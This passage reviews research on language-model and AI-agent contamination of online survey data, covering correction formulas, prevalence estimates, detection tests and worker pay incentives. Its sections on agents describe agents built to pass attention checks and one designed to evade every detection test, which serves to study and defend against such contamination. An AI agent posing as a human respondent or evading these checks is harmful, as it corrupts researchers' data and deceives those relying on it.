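true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Zhang, Katoh and Pei found that GPT-3.5 flagged 30.55% of answers in the three surveys conducted after ChatGPT's release, and that its false-positive rate in the 2021 surveys was 6.16%. They could not measure its sensitivity. If it was 80%, the true share of model-written answers in the later surveys was (0.3055 − 0.0616) / (0.80 − 0.0616) = 0.33, or 33%. With a sensitivity of 60% the share would be 45%, and with 100% it would be 26%.

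The formula also assumes that the error rates stay the same from one survey to another, and here they clearly did not. In a later survey, from July 2023, answers averaged only 14 words. GPT-4 flagged 32% of them, less than the 42% of 2021 answers it had wrongly flagged. With a sensitivity of 80%, the formula gives a true share of −27%, which is impossible. GPT-3.5's figures give 58% for the same survey.

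A usable estimate requires measuring the false-positive rate on human answers to the same questions and the sensitivity on answers from the chatbots that workers currently use. Nobody has done this for Xu and Malkin's rules, so their figures of 8% and 83.7% are not corrected for misclassified answers. The 8% is also subject to random error, because it represents 4 people out of 50 and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

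### False accusations and recorded keystrokes

The correction estimates how many answers came from a model, but not which ones. As with attention checks, a flag is weaker evidence when the behavior it detects is rare, so if hardly anyone uses a model, many of the flags may be false positives.

A falsely accused worker can lose the payment and, if the requester rejects the work, end up with a lower approval rate, which shuts them out of other studies. Workers can hardly prove their innocence. Honest people sometimes write in another program and paste the result, and someone who dictates because typing is painful also produces long answers with few keystrokes. Text detectors can also disadvantage people who write in a second language, though Wang and colleagues found that their method flagged non-native speakers less often than native speakers. They still recommend that a person review each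 flag, and advise against using the scores as grounds for exclusion or refusing payment. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including the workers they suspected.

Of the 44 researchers in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* who had seen model-written answers, 57% excluded them, 27% kept them with a label and 25% set them aside for separate analysis. Some did more than one of these. Labelling seems the better choice for a human reference, as it does with people who fail attention checks.

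Recording keystrokes intrudes on everyone's privacy, including that of the large majority who type their own answers. A full log contains sentences that people wrote and then deleted, and in a survey about moral questions these may be more private than what they submitted. It can also capture clipboard contents, such as a password pasted by mistake. Checking an anonymous answer with a leading model carries a different risk, because the text may be enough for the model to identify the writer. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users from the text alone.

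WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises researchers to record only how text was entered, such as by typing or pasting, and never sensitive content. This information is enough to apply most of the rules above. The survey page could count keystrokes, check in the browser whether a long pasted passage came from outside the survey, and store only the results. But nobody could then check the pasted text in a dispute, so a worker who had pasted their own notes would have no record to support them.

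## How often crowdworkers use language models

Estimates of language model use among crowdworkers range from 1% to over 80%, in large part because studies measure different things. Some measure worker-level prevalence, the share of workers who have ever used a model on a task. Others measure submission-level prevalence, the share of submitted tasks on which workers used one, which can be far lower.

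### The medical summaries of 2023

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33 to 46% of MTurk workers had used a language model on a writing task. They paid workers $1 to summarize a medical journal abstract in at least 100 words, which they expected to take about four minutes. Around 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, 44 workers submitted 48 summaries, and 46 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

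The task came from a 2019 study of how information gets lost as people pass it on, so the researchers already had 128 summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed. They used ChatGPT to generate 320 more from the same instructions and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier was right about 99% of the time on summaries held back for testing, and 97% on summaries of abstracts it had not seen in training. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, detected only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

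The classifier gives each summary a probability of being model-written. Of the 46 summaries, 21 (46%) scored above 50%, and 15 (33%) scored above 98%. The well-known range of 33% to 46% therefore reflects the choice of cut-off. The small sample adds more uncertainty than that choice does, as the confidence intervals for the two estimates together span 20% to 61%.

The researchers also recorded typing and pasting, which the classifier did not use. Only five summaries involved no pasting. The classifier called all five human at the stricter cut-off, but this is weak evidence that it rarely mislabels human writing, because a false-positive rate as high as 45% could still produce no errors in five cases. The pasted text is more informative. Many workers had pasted passages from the abstract and rearranged them, but 13 of the pasted summaries had little text in common with the abstract, and the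 classifier attributed 10 of these to a model.

This task was easy to do with a chatbot. A model can summarise a medical abstract much faster than a person can, and the instructions work as a prompt without changes. The logs showed that workers often copied them. The task also didn't require workers to give their opinions. Rating an act from −4 to +4, by contrast, takes a few seconds, so a worker may not save any time by consulting a chatbot. Veselovsky and colleagues said it was unclear whether their estimate would apply to tasks less suited to a language model.

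A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same task to 168 people on Prolific and estimated that 33 to 35% used a model. They also ran an experiment on preventing model use. In the group with no restrictions, 28% used a model by the classifier's estimate, 16% admitted using one, and 11% showed near-certain signs of it, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting leftover text from the ChatGPT page. Across the whole experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers who showed such signs admitted using a model. Some had been told not to use one, which gave them a reason to deny it.

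### What workers report

Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero asked about 800 Prolific users whether they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions, and 34% said they had. About a quarter of the sample did so sometimes and fewer than 10% very frequently (Zulkey, 2024, *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*). The researchers had promised participants that admitting it would not affect their eligibility for later studies.

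The 34% figure is a share of workers, so it does not show how many answers came from a model. People who were new to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to report using one. If those reports are accurate, model text replaces a larger share of answers in some groups than in others, which will distort surveys that compare the groups' values even if the overall rate is low.

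Zhang, Xu and Alvero also compared model-written answers with human answers from three studies conducted before ChatGPT's release. The human answers were more concrete and emotional, and they contained more dehumanizing language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. The models' answers were more uniform and positive. A survey with many such answers could therefore understate how hostile people are to each other. However, the researchers generated the model answers themselves, and a worker who asks a chatbot to tidy up a hostile opinion may get something closer to the original.

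Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024), in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, surveyed workers on MTurk, Prolific and Clickworker at two points in time. MTurk workers reported using generative AI much more often than workers on Prolific or Clickworker, and reported use did not change between surveys. Of the 155 researchers whose survey responses were analysed in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, nine said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

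### What the 45% figure counts

Rilla and colleagues write in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that they saw evidently model-mediated answers in up to 45% of submissions. In their more detailed account, 45% is the share of participants in a Prolific pilot study who copied, pasted or did both on a page with an open-ended question, which is a broader category than evident model use.

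Some of those answers were obviously model-written, including overly abstract summaries of the study's instructions. But copying or pasting alone is weak evidence of model use. Even in the Prolific summarising study, where the temptation was stronger, the classifier labelled as model-written only 55% of the summaries by workers who had copied text, and 9% of the rest. The 45% is best read as an upper bound on model use for that one page, though only a rough one because it misses retyped answers.

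In the main study, Rilla and colleagues blocked copying and pasting, and 4.7% of participants tried anyway.

### Matching chat histories to submissions

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained much more direct evidence from 408 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who shared their ChatGPT histories and Prolific records. All of them used ChatGPT at least once a week. They had made 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026, an average of about 1,750 each.

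The researchers identified assisted submissions in three steps:

1. They looked for ChatGPT messages that a worker had sent between starting and finishing a study. They found at least one in 12,564 submissions, or 1.76%.
2. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read those conversations and judged whether they concerned the study.
3. If they did, it judged whether ChatGPT had supplied or materially added to an answer that the study wanted from the participant. Translating or polishing an answer that the worker had already given did not count.

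This measure is close to the contamination rate because it depends on who supplied the substance of the answer. It also catches people who retype a chatbot's reply, which a test for pasting would miss. The lead author coded 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand and agreed with the model on 88.

Workers had used ChatGPT on 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.32%). Although 68.4% of the workers had used it at least once, only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions. The researchers found no trend in its use over the three years, even though ChatGPT went from a novelty to an everyday tool.

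The top 5% of workers, 21 people, made 64.1% of the assisted submissions, and without them the overall rate falls to 0.40%. The published figures imply that, as a group, these 21 used ChatGPT on only 5 to 6% of their own submissions.

Workers who used ChatGPT usually did so for only part of a study. In 40% of assisted submissions, the worker had a single exchange with ChatGPT. In the rest, the time between the first and last message typically covered 29% of the study. ChatGPT therefore probably produced less than 1% of individual answers.

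Workers used ChatGPT for more than writing and looking up facts. Of the assisted submissions, 55.1% involved a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude, preference or evaluation, and 52.2% involved knowledge or reasoning. Fixed-format answers, such as choices and ratings, appeared in 52.6%, and free-form answers in 57.5%. These shares overlap because one submission can contain several kinds of answer. Prolific's detector for model-written answers examines only open-ended questions, so it cannot detect model use in ratings.

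### Workers were almost always paid

Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment and 99.7% of the others. They paid the worker in all 60 cases where the conversation showed that the study prohibited AI and the researcher had made a payment decision.

The approval rates show that using ChatGPT almost never cost a worker money, though the researchers may still have excluded some of the answers they paid for. Sehgal and colleagues usually couldn't see a study's rules, so the rates don't show how often workers broke them.

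### Why fewer workers admit it

In July 2026, the same team surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers without selecting them for AI use. It asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes.

The others took part in a list experiment, which lets people admit something without revealing it individually. Participants report how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones, and only some participants' lists include an extra statement about AI use. If the average count is 1.50 without that statement and 1.64 with it, the statement must be true of about 14% of people. The actual estimate was 14.2% (confidence interval 9.7 to 18.7%). This is not significantly higher than the share who reported AI use when asked directly, so there is no clear sign that people were hiding it, although the interval is wide enough that some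 may have been.

The survey reports are still hard to reconcile with the chat histories. In a follow-up with 500 of the surveyed workers, 63% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68.4% of weekly users have used it on a study, then at least 43% of all workers have, about three times the survey estimate. Forgetting probably explains part of the gap, since someone who asked ChatGPT for help twice in 1,750 submissions may not remember it.

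Classification errors may explain another part. The 325 workers with any overlapping conversations had an average of about 17 overlapping submissions that the model classified as unassisted. If it misclassified 5% of unassisted overlaps as assisted, a worker with 17 of them who never had help would have a 58% chance of being counted as a user. The same errors would add only about 0.04 percentage points to the submission-level figure, so the 1.00% is much less sensitive to such errors than the 68.4%.

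### How far the 1% could be off

The records cover only ChatGPT, and 76.5% of the 408 workers also used another AI service more than once a month. If those services helped with as many submissions as ChatGPT did, and never the same ones, the true rate would be 2%. But the study left out people who use ChatGPT less than weekly. If they make up 37% of workers, submit as often as the others and never use ChatGPT on studies, the ChatGPT rate across all workers would fall to 0.63%.

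A more serious concern is that the sample consists of volunteers. Of 2,884 people who qualified for the original study, 767 completed it and donated their ChatGPT histories, and 425 of those later uploaded their Prolific records. People who refused the later request had used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. But that comparison does not cover the much larger group who never donated a history, and someone who hands most of their paid work to a chatbot has an obvious reason not to donate one. If 2% of workers delegated everything and none of them volunteered, the true rate would be about 3%. The donated histories would also omit any conversations that workers had deleted.

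Sehgal and colleagues may also have overestimated how often workers used ChatGPT's answers. They could see what ChatGPT wrote but not what the workers submitted, and some workers may have read an answer and ignored it.

### Comparing the estimates

| Source | Platform | Task | Date | Method | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk | Summarising abstracts | June 2023 | Trained classifier | 46 summaries | 33–46% |
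| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific | Summarising abstracts | July 2023 | Trained classifier | 168 summaries | 33–35% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Prolific | Open-ended survey questions | By 2024 | Self-report | About 800 workers, ever | 34% |
| Rilla and colleagues | Prolific | Page with an open question | By 2025 | Any copying or pasting | Pilot participants | 45% |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific | Three studies | May–July 2025 | Keystrokes | 928 participants | About 9% |
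| Xu and Malkin | Prolific | Five-minute survey | July–August 2025 | Pasting and self-report | 50 participants | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk | Five-minute survey | July–August 2025 | Pasting and self-report | 49 participants | 83.7% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | Any study | July 2026 | Direct question; list experiment | 2,500 workers, ever | 11%; 14% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | Any study | 2022–2026 | ChatGPT records | 408 weekly users, ever | 68.4% |
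| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | Any study | 2022–2026 | ChatGPT records | 712,930 submissions | 1.00% |

The platform clearly matters in the two rows from Xu and Malkin, who ran the same survey on both platforms. But 40.8% of their MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some people may have made more than one of the flagged submissions. Most of the table is about Prolific, though, and estimates there still range from 1% to 68%.

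The type of task explains a large part of that. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), a review, puts text-heavy tasks at the highest risk and supervised or identity-vetted settings at lower risk. The 1% need not conflict with the 8 or 9% that other researchers found in surveys with open questions, because it is an average over every kind of study, including many that ask for no writing. Free-form answers were involved in 57.5% of assisted submissions, or 0.57% of all submissions. If only one study in ten asked for free-form writing, a figure invented for illustration, the rate within those studies would be 5.7%, not far below what the other researchers found.

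Screening also affects the figures. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, criticise another audit of an online platform for reporting its rate without first applying known methods to detect and limit model use. They argue that a typical researcher would see a lower rate after routine quality controls. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. They are right that the rate among incoming answers can differ from the rate in the final dataset, but researchers can't assume that their usual checks lower the rate, since checks for inattention can miss model-written answers.

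### How 68% and 1% can both be true

Take 100 workers who each make 1,000 submissions:

| Workers | Assisted submissions each | Assisted submissions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 137 | 685 |
| 63 | 5 | 315 |
| 32 | 0 | 0 |

In this group, 68 of the 100 workers have used a chatbot at least once. They did so on 1,000 of 100,000 submissions, or 1%, and five people account for more than two thirds of those submissions. A study of 300 such workers would include about 204 who had used a chatbot on some study, but only about three who used one on that study.

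The share of workers who have ever used a chatbot also rises with the number of submissions examined per worker. If every worker had a 1% chance of using one on each submission, 10% would have done so after 10 submissions, 63% after 100 and over 99% after 500, although neither their habits nor the quality of the data would have changed. The 408 workers averaged 1,750 submissions each, so at that rate nearly all of them would have used ChatGPT at least once. Nearly a third had not, which is another sign that use is spread unevenly among workers.

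### Which figure to use for a value survey

Someone planning a survey of moral values needs to know what share of submissions involve a language model, because each participant contributes one submission to the human reference. For a Prolific survey that collects only ratings, 1% is a reasonable starting estimate. The rate may be even lower for ratings alone, since only about half of the assisted submissions involved fixed-format answers. If participants also have to explain their ratings in writing, the 8 to 9% from Xu and Malkin and from Asher and colleagues is a safer assumption for the explanations. It is less clear how this affects the ratings, since those participants may have chosen their ratings themselves.

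The 55.1% is a share of the assisted submissions, and nobody has counted how many of the 712,930 submissions required a subjective answer. The figure therefore does not show that people delegate moral judgments as readily as factual questions.

Labelling projects need a different calculation because some workers label far more items than others. If one person supplies 15% of the labels and copies them all from a chatbot, at least 15% of the labels are contaminated, whatever the average rate on the platform. Checking the most productive workers first is therefore worthwhile.

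None of these figures applies directly to a new survey. The MTurk estimates are now useful mainly for judging old datasets. The 1% estimate comes from experienced Prolific workers in three countries, so it is weak evidence about platforms that don't verify identities or surveys posted on social media. Its data end in February 2026 and exclude AI agents that complete surveys without going through a worker's ChatGPT account. Workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer tasks, so even on Prolific, ChatGPT use might be above average in a 40-minute moral survey.

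A small pilot cannot establish how often crowdworkers use language models. If workers use them for 1% of submissions, a pilot with 100 participants has a 37% chance of including no such submissions, so even a perfect detector would find nothing. At 3%, the chance is still about 5%.

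## AI agents that complete whole surveys: capability and observed numbers

The 1% rate from Sehgal and colleagues leaves out AI agents that complete whole surveys on their own. An agent damages value data more than a worker's occasional use of a language model does, because every rating the agent submits comes from a language model.

Concern about agents grew in November 2025, when the political scientist Sean Westwood reported in the journal PNAS that a survey-taking agent he had built passed 99.8% of standard attention checks over 6,000 trials. His abstract, reprinted in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), describes a potentially existential threat to unsupervised online research. Justin Sulik replied in the Association for Psychological Science article that something can be possible without being common.

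### Help, a survey link and a hidden account

Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood and others run together three kinds of AI use:

- A person takes the survey and uses a language model for some answers, usually the open-ended ones.
- A person gives an agent the link to a survey, and the agent completes it.
- An agent operates inside a managed panel with no person involved. It has its own account, takes part repeatedly and stays undetected.

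Running an agent on one's own survey, as Westwood did, shows that it can complete a survey once given the link, but not that it can operate inside a panel. For that, it would also need a credible account history and would have to avoid the platform's checks on devices and on patterns across many surveys. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, compares the first task to taking money from a piggy bank and the second to taking it from a bank vault.

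Rothschild and colleagues are right that Westwood did not test the harder task. But value data can suffer even if agents never do that task, because a real worker with a genuine account history can pass the identity checks and then hand a survey link to an agent. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) describes the people who deploy agents as participants trying to earn a few dollars. A rule of one account per person limits how many surveys each worker can spoil, so the damage depends on how many workers use agents.

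Surveys open to anyone with the link lack even that protection. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that researchers launched in September 2025, expecting about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks, but the number jumped to 2,334 in the fourth, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. They may have been right, but simple scripts flooded the Rutgers survey in much the same way in 2020.

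### Two field measurements

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by Prolific, attributed suspect MTurk answers to old-fashioned scripts. The researchers recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 conditions on 10 platforms. The platforms were either direct panels, which recruit and manage their own participants, or marketplaces, which combine respondents from many suppliers. The researchers used an automated check for signs that software was operating the survey, plus six behavioural indicators. They flagged 11 to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform.

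The researchers also ran three chatbots through the survey to see what a language model's answers would look like. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures and far better than the flagged respondents.

This makes scripts the more likely explanation but does not rule out language models. In *Authenticity checks*, Gordon (2026) describes another test where five agents each completed a survey 25 times. People answered paired questions consistently 85% of the time, while the agents' rates ranged from 27% to 91%. An agent that performs badly could therefore be mistaken for an old script.

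Gordon and colleagues found that differences in human data quality between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or chatbot help. Bradley (2026), Prolific's chief executive, reports in *The AI agent debate in online research* that each respondent who met a strict quality threshold cost $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces. Prolific is a direct panel, so Bradley has an interest in this comparison. But Douglas and colleagues, who had no platform funding, also found that a high-quality respondent cost several times more through Qualtrics than on Prolific.

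Zhang, Walatka and colleagues included the typing test among 12 AI detection tests in a survey that they gave to people in person, to several AI agents and to samples from seven platforms. They kept the five tests that fewer than 2% of in-person participants and more than 40% of the commercial agents' submissions failed. These were the typing test, a question that should be much harder for people than for a language model, two instructions in text that only software can read, and reCAPTCHA, Google's automatic score for how human a visitor's behaviour looks. They dropped some of the others because more than 16% of in-person participants failed them.

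A respondent who failed any of the five tests counted as a possible agent. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed at least one, while commercial agents working alone did so every time.

| Sample | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0% | 2.4% | – |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% | 4% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6% |
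| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% | 9% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% | 10% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% | 12% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 18% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% | 40% |

The last column is corrected for false positives in the usual way, using a false-positive rate of 2.4% and assuming that the tests catch every agent. For Prolific, this gives (6.0 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4) = 3.7%, which rounds to 4%.

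### How much the correction can be trusted

The 4% estimate for Prolific may not reflect real agents, because the failure rate there was not significantly different from the rate among people tested in person. The estimates also assume that the tests catch every agent, which could be wrong. When a person assisted one commercial agent, ChatGPT Atlas, the tests flagged only 66.7% of its submissions, although a problem with the survey's design may have lowered that figure. If the tests caught the same share of agents on the platforms, the estimates would rise to 6% for Prolific and 60% for MTurk.

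The 2.4% failure rate is probably too low for honest people answering at home. Research assistants ran the in-person survey, and few people would look up an answer or paste in text in front of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour could explain some of the failures online. If 6% of honest people at home failed at least one test, the estimate for Prolific would drop to zero, while the estimate for MTurk would still be 37%.

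The typing test gives a tighter limit. It flagged every submission by the commercial agents working alone and by six agents that independent experts had designed to avoid detection without knowing what the tests were. On Prolific, it flagged three of 200 respondents, who could have been either agents or people pasting text. Another nine failed one of the other tests but passed the typing test, which none of those agents did, so they were probably people.

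### Why the two studies differ

The gap between estimates for Prolific needs little explanation, because three possible agents among 200 respondents is compatible with a true rate below 1%. The gaps are larger for the platforms in the middle of the table and for MTurk, where Gordon and colleagues flagged at most 16% and Zhang and colleagues flagged 41%.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. Gordon and colleagues looked mainly for automation, whereas a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer can fail a typing test. Such people were common in Xu and Malkin's MTurk sample, most of which they had flagged for chatbot use. Zhang and colleagues can't say how many of the people they flagged had used a chatbot only for help.

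The samples differed too. Gordon and colleagues recruited people with high approval ratings, which may have kept out some bad accounts. Zhang and colleagues had small samples on several platforms. For example, the 11.8% for Cint Theorem is nine of 76 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 21%.

The automated check used by Gordon and colleagues may also miss agents. Its perfect result in Prolific's test involved only five agents, and agents that other people build may behave differently. Still, the check would have to miss a lot of them to explain the gap. On a platform where 9% of respondents were agents, it would have to miss about eight in nine to flag only 1%.

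Both studies could have missed a very sophisticated agent. One expert who knew all of Zhang and colleagues' tests built an agent that the tests never flagged. But it took an average of 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 minutes for people, and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such agents are unlikely to be common because they lose money. That may change, since some surveys pay far more than $1 and Gordon, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, expects agents to become cheaper to build and harder to detect.

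### A moral question that the flagged respondents shifted

Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed the AI tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. The MTurk sample averaged 2.33 and the in-person sample 0.86. Without those who failed, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

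Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that AI answers can shift a survey's results. However, people who have a chatbot complete surveys for them probably consider it acceptable, so some of the high ratings may be sincere. If so, excluding these people would remove real opinions on the question the survey asked. The exclusion cut the MTurk average nearly in half, so a researcher using these ratings as a human reference would need to know which explanation is right.

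### Tests aimed at agents

Ordinary attention checks do little to screen out agents. In Prolific's test with five agents, 86% of people and 68% of the agents' submissions passed the attention checks. If 1% of a sample were agents like these, excluding everyone who failed would reduce their share only to 0.8%. If the agents passed 99.8% of the time, as Westwood's did, their share would rise to 1.2%, because the checks would remove a larger proportion of people than of agents.

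Some researchers use visual tasks instead. Bleeker and Gotsch's *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) proposes one meant to confirm that a person is present. Of 182 managers recruited through Prolific, 181 passed, as did all 27 students who took it in a laboratory. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check from *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* by Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026).

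Other visual tasks are too hard for people. In Prolific's test, only 71% of people passed a set of three tasks, most of which were based on optical illusions. Suppose a sample of 1,000 includes 10 agents, and a visual test catches all of them. If the test wrongly fails 0.5% of people, it flags about five people along with the 10 agents. If it wrongly fails 29%, as Prolific's set did, it flags 287 people, and agents make up only about 3% of those flagged.

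Any visual test also excludes people who cannot see it, and Bleeker and Gotsch advise warning participants about the possible risk to people with photosensitive epilepsy. Passing the test shows that a person was present for that question, but they could still use an agent to answer the others.

### The dispute over the evidence

In a 2026 reply in PNAS, Westwood and Samuel Frederick also argued that AI is already contaminating surveys. They described an audit that examined typing speed and pasting on one platform. According to Sehgal and colleagues, they projected that AI assistance at a rate of 4.4% would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points.

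To move a percentage by 2.3 points, 4.4% of answers would have to differ from the rest by about 52 points (0.044 × 52 ≈ 2.3). A difference that large could occur on a question that chatbots nearly always answer the same way and people do not. At the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues observed, the same difference would shift the result by about half a point.

Besides criticising this audit's lack of routine quality controls, Rothschild and colleagues consider its label "AI contamination" too vague. The label covers both a person getting help and an agent working alone, and evidence of pasting cannot distinguish the two. Westwood and Frederick also did not publish their questionnaire, sampling protocol or analysis, and Westwood has withheld the code for his agent. Without these, other researchers cannot tell how much of the reported rate is due to the method. In May 2026, PNAS rejected the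 letter containing these criticisms.

Gordon adds that Westwood never compared his agent with real respondents. This weakens the claim that the agent's answers look human, but not the finding that it passes attention checks.

Westwood turned down an invitation to work on Gordon and colleagues' study. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that its closed detector made the findings impossible to verify. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it. The others said Prolific did not pay them for their contributions.

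The company's stake has since become more direct. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* promises researchers credits worth twice the cost of any submission that its own bot check flags in a qualifying study, so Prolific loses money on every agent it reports. This does not show that the count was wrong, and Zhang and colleagues, who work at universities, also found the lowest failure rate on Prolific. But their result supports Prolific's place in the ranking better than it supports a rate of 1% or less on the other platforms.

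Unusual human response times can be mistaken for a bot's. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suggested that bots might already have entered one of their Prolific datasets, because some response times were unusual. In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) reanalysed the data, compared them with data from a similar offline task, and concluded that the concern was unfounded. Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that their evidence did not establish that bots were present, but they maintained their warning and added videos of bots completing three typical experiments.

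The two sides partly agree. Westwood told the Association for Psychological Science that the most common form of fraud is probably still people rushing through surveys for money. Litman, who thinks the present threat is exaggerated, said that agents could soon become a serious problem.

Developers of agents and detectors also have a reason to keep their code secret, since it would help people cheat or evade detection. The only agent that evaded all of Zhang and colleagues' tests was the one whose designer knew what they were. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers vary their tests and keep developing new ones. By contrast, Survey Data Quality Lab's *Data Quality Hub* publishes the definition of every check it uses to compare platforms, so anyone can repeat the comparison, but cheats can also learn what to expect.

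A blind trial could test agents and detectors without making either public. Slides from a market research conference held by Quirk's (2026) describe plans for one, with 500 real people and 500 submissions from each competing agent. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology would keep the record of which submissions came from people and which from agents, and the trial would rank detectors on the agents they caught and the people they wrongly flagged.

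## Pay, piece rates and the reasons workers take shortcuts

Crowdwork pays by the piece, so someone who clicks through a survey in five minutes earns as much as someone who reads it carefully for fifteen, and has ten minutes left for another task. Most shortcuts are also free for the worker, although the most evasive AI agent in Zhang and colleagues' study cost more to run than the survey paid.

### What a shortcut is worth

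A simple model shows how strong this incentive is:

hourly income = pay per task × chance of approval / hours per task

Suppose a survey pays $2 and takes 15 minutes to do carefully. If researchers approve 99% of a careful worker's submissions, that worker earns $2 × 0.99 / 0.25 = $7.92 an hour. A worker who clicks through in five minutes can submit twelve surveys an hour and earns $21.60 even if researchers reject one in ten. Researchers would have to reject 1 − 7.92 / 24 = 67% of the careless submissions before this worker earned no more than the careful one.

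Workers also spend unpaid time finding surveys. If each one takes five minutes to find, the careful worker's income drops to $5.94 an hour and the careless worker's to $10.80. The break-even rejection rate also drops, from 67% to about 50%, because clicking faster does not speed up the search. If few surveys are available, rushing frees up time but doesn't increase the worker's income.

A rejection can also cost future work, because many requesters filter by approval rate. Suppose each rejection costs the worker L dollars in later earnings. The expected income from a task is then the pay times the chance of approval, minus L times the chance of rejection. For the same survey, with no search time, the results are as follows:

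| Future earnings lost per rejection (L) | Rejection rate at which the shortcut stops paying |
|---|---|
| $0 | 67% |
| $5 | 19% |
| $20 | 6.4% |
| $100 | 1.6% |

The size of L depends on the worker's record. A worker whose approval rate is exactly at a 95% cut-off needs 19 approvals in a row to get back to it after one more rejection. If the tasks open to them in the meantime each pay $1 less, the rejection costs them $19. A worker exactly at a 98% cut-off would need 49 approvals.

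Experienced workers risk much less from each rejection. The people in Sehgal and colleagues' study had made about 1,750 submissions each, and a worker with that many could have 35 rejected without falling below a 98% approval rate.

In that study, researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, so the rejection rate was below every break-even rate in the table. If workers cared only about money, they would have used ChatGPT whenever it saved time, but they used it on 1% of submissions.

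Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, propose a model that leaves room for other motives. A worker chooses the quality of work, q, that gives the highest value of

U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base pay and b is a possible bonus. The two probabilities are the worker's own estimates, possibly wrong, of how likely work of quality q is to earn each payment. The last term, c(q), is the burden of doing the work, which can be negative if the worker enjoys it. Some people probably enjoy judging moral dilemmas, and a dislike of cheating would also make a shortcut less attractive.

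### What workers earn

*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) provides the most detailed record of earnings on MTurk. It uses logs of 3.8 million tasks from 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017. The workers had installed a browser plugin that showed them the hourly rate of each task. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour and the mean was $3.13. Only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, which requesters did not have to pay because MTurk workers counted as contractors.

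The average requester paid much more, $11.58 an hour, but a few requesters posted a great many badly paid tasks, one of them more than 400,000. Surveys were among the better-paid tasks, with a median of $4.88 an hour, compared with $1.24 for a large group of data transcription tasks.

Workers spent almost a third of the recorded time on tasks they accepted but returned without submitting, and they were not paid for this time. This share is probably an overestimate. The median returned task lasted 28 seconds but the mean was more than six minutes, so a few very long tasks must account for most of the hours, and some workers may have left a task open and walked away. The plugin also double-counted time when a worker held several tasks at once. Correcting for that raises the median wage to $2.11, which is still very low.

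Workers also lose time on surveys they turn out not to qualify for. Suppose that for every $2 survey a worker completes in 15 minutes, they spend three unpaid minutes answering questions on each of two others before being rejected as ineligible. Their income falls from $8.00 to $5.71 an hour. They could avoid most of this loss by guessing what the researcher is looking for and lying to qualify.

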